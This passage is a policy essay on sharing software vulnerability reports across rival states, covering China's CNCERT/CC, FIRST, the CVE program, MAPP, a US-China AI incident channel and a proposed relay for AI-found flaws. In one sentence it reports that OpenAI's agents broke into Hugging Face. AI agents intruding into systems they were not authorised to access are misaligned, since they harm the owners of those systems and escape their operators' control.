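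CNCERT/CC, China's national CERT, says it has more than 250 partner organizations in about 80 countries. It belongs to the Asia-Pacific network APCERT and has met with its Japanese and South Korean counterparts about once a year under a 2011 agreement. It was still listed in FIRST's directory in July 2026.

Most of what these teams send each other concerns attacks already happening. A Japanese team might report that a server in Guangzhou hosts a fake page for a Tokyo bank and ask CNCERT/CC to get it taken down. Such a message reveals little, because the criminals who built the page already know about it and the address will be useless in a week.

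Sharing an unpatched flaw is riskier, and how much riskier depends on whose software it is in. If an American researcher finds one in a cheap Chinese camera and the maker never answers, CNCERT/CC could probably find someone at the company and explain the problem in Chinese. CNCERT/CC would then know about the unpatched flaw, but if the maker had answered, CNCERT/CC should have learned of it anyway through the maker's mandatory report. When Anthropic needs an outside coordinator for a Chinese vendor that doesn't answer, CNCERT/CC would be an obvious, if uncomfortable, choice.

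Now suppose the flaw is in a Cisco router that Chinese banks use. Telling CNCERT/CC before Cisco has a patch would give the Chinese state a way into American networks as well, and the banks couldn't repair the router anyway. Cisco should fix the flaw first. Then, at the same time as everyone else, CNCERT/CC could get the patch notice and a description of what an attack looks like, which would help the banks and add almost no risk.

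CNCERT/CC could therefore receive some AI findings about software used in China, if it can do something useful with them before a patch exists. Giving it the model itself would be much harder to justify. The case for sending anything secret to Russia's NKTsKI, which belongs to the FSB, is weaker.

### Hotlines between governments

In 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed that the American and Russian CERTs would regularly exchange technical information about threats to critical systems. They also set up a direct line for serious cyber incidents. Cooperation of this kind largely ended after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but the line remained in place, and Obama's administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election.

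In September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. It seems closer in purpose to the Cold War hotline with Moscow than to a CERT. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the US government could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

Few other details are public. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries would discuss, so they had probably not settled what counts as an incident or who has to report one. Neither side is reported to have proposed using it to report flaws in each other's products. It would be poorly suited to that, because diplomats would have to pass along thousands of technical reports and each government would see every flaw before the vendor did.

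### What has lasted

Cooperation between rival states generally seems to last longest where little secret information is shared. Chinese and Russian companies still assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products, and CNCERT/CC still exchanges notices about attacks, but FIRST's confidential groups shut out Huawei and the Russians.

| | On the US Entity List | In FIRST | Assigns CVE numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
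| Huawei | Yes | Suspended in 2019, perhaps since readmitted | Yes |
| Hikvision and Dahua | Yes | In the directory in 2026 | Yes |
| ZTE | No | In the directory in 2026 | Yes |
| Kaspersky | Yes | Suspended in 2022, status unclear | Yes |
| CNCERT/CC | No | In the directory in 2026 | No |

But the suspensions fit the rule only indirectly, since no leak caused them. FIRST acted because it feared breaking the law. If it had mainly feared secrets reaching Beijing, it would have started with CNCERT/CC, which is much closer to the Chinese state than Huawei is.

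Secrecy is part of what creates the legal risk in the Huawei case, because a private warning to a listed company might need an export license, while a public CVE record falls outside the export rules. Secrecy explains less about FIRST's suspension of its Russian members in 2022. Sanctions also restrict services, even when no secrets are involved, and FIRST suspended those members as a group instead of checking which of them were blocked.

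MAPP is an exception. Chinese companies kept receiving early warnings through it until 2025, despite the leak in 2012, which was longer than Huawei's nine years in FIRST. A secret exchange can evidently last a long time if the party that owns the secrets benefits enough and no law forces it to stop.

### A relay for AI findings

The CVE program is the least suitable of these bodies for passing AI-found flaws on to vendors that can't get the models, since it handles CVE numbers and public records. It does publish a security contact for every CNA, so a researcher who found a flaw in a Dahua camera would not have to search for the right inbox. But most of the obscure makers that are hardest to reach are not CNAs.

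FIRST is better equipped to act as a relay because it has secure channels, includes hundreds of vendors and national teams as members, and publishes guidelines for handling flaws that affect several companies. According to FIRST's *Press Releases*, in 2021 it also took over the work of ICASI, an industry group set up in 2008 to coordinate such cases. If Mythos found a flaw in a component that Cisco, Huawei and Nokia all use, FIRST could help them agree on a release date, so that no company's patch exposed the others.

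The relay would first need written permission from the US government. The Commerce Department could extend its exemption for flaw reports to Huawei so that it covers every listed vendor and explicitly includes reports sent through a coordinator. Its exception for standards bodies shows that it is willing to write such a rule when American companies would otherwise lose out. The Treasury would also have to issue a license for Russian vendors under blocking sanctions. Moving the relay to Geneva or Tokyo wouldn't avoid all of these requirements, because American export controls can apply to American technology abroad.

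The relay should also set a publication date for each report and send it only to the people who must fix the flaw. Posting a flaw in a Huawei router to a group with hundreds of members would repeat MAPP on a larger scale. The relay would also need funding for engineers to check the findings, since FIRST's working groups run on volunteers and Anthropic alone has tens of thousands of findings waiting for review.

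A relay would mostly add delay for a company like ZTE, which has a security team and isn't on the Entity List, because Anthropic or Google could email it directly. A relay would be worth using when a camera maker doesn't answer, when a cautious lawyer won't let anyone write to a vendor on the Entity List, or when companies on both sides have to patch the same component on the same day.
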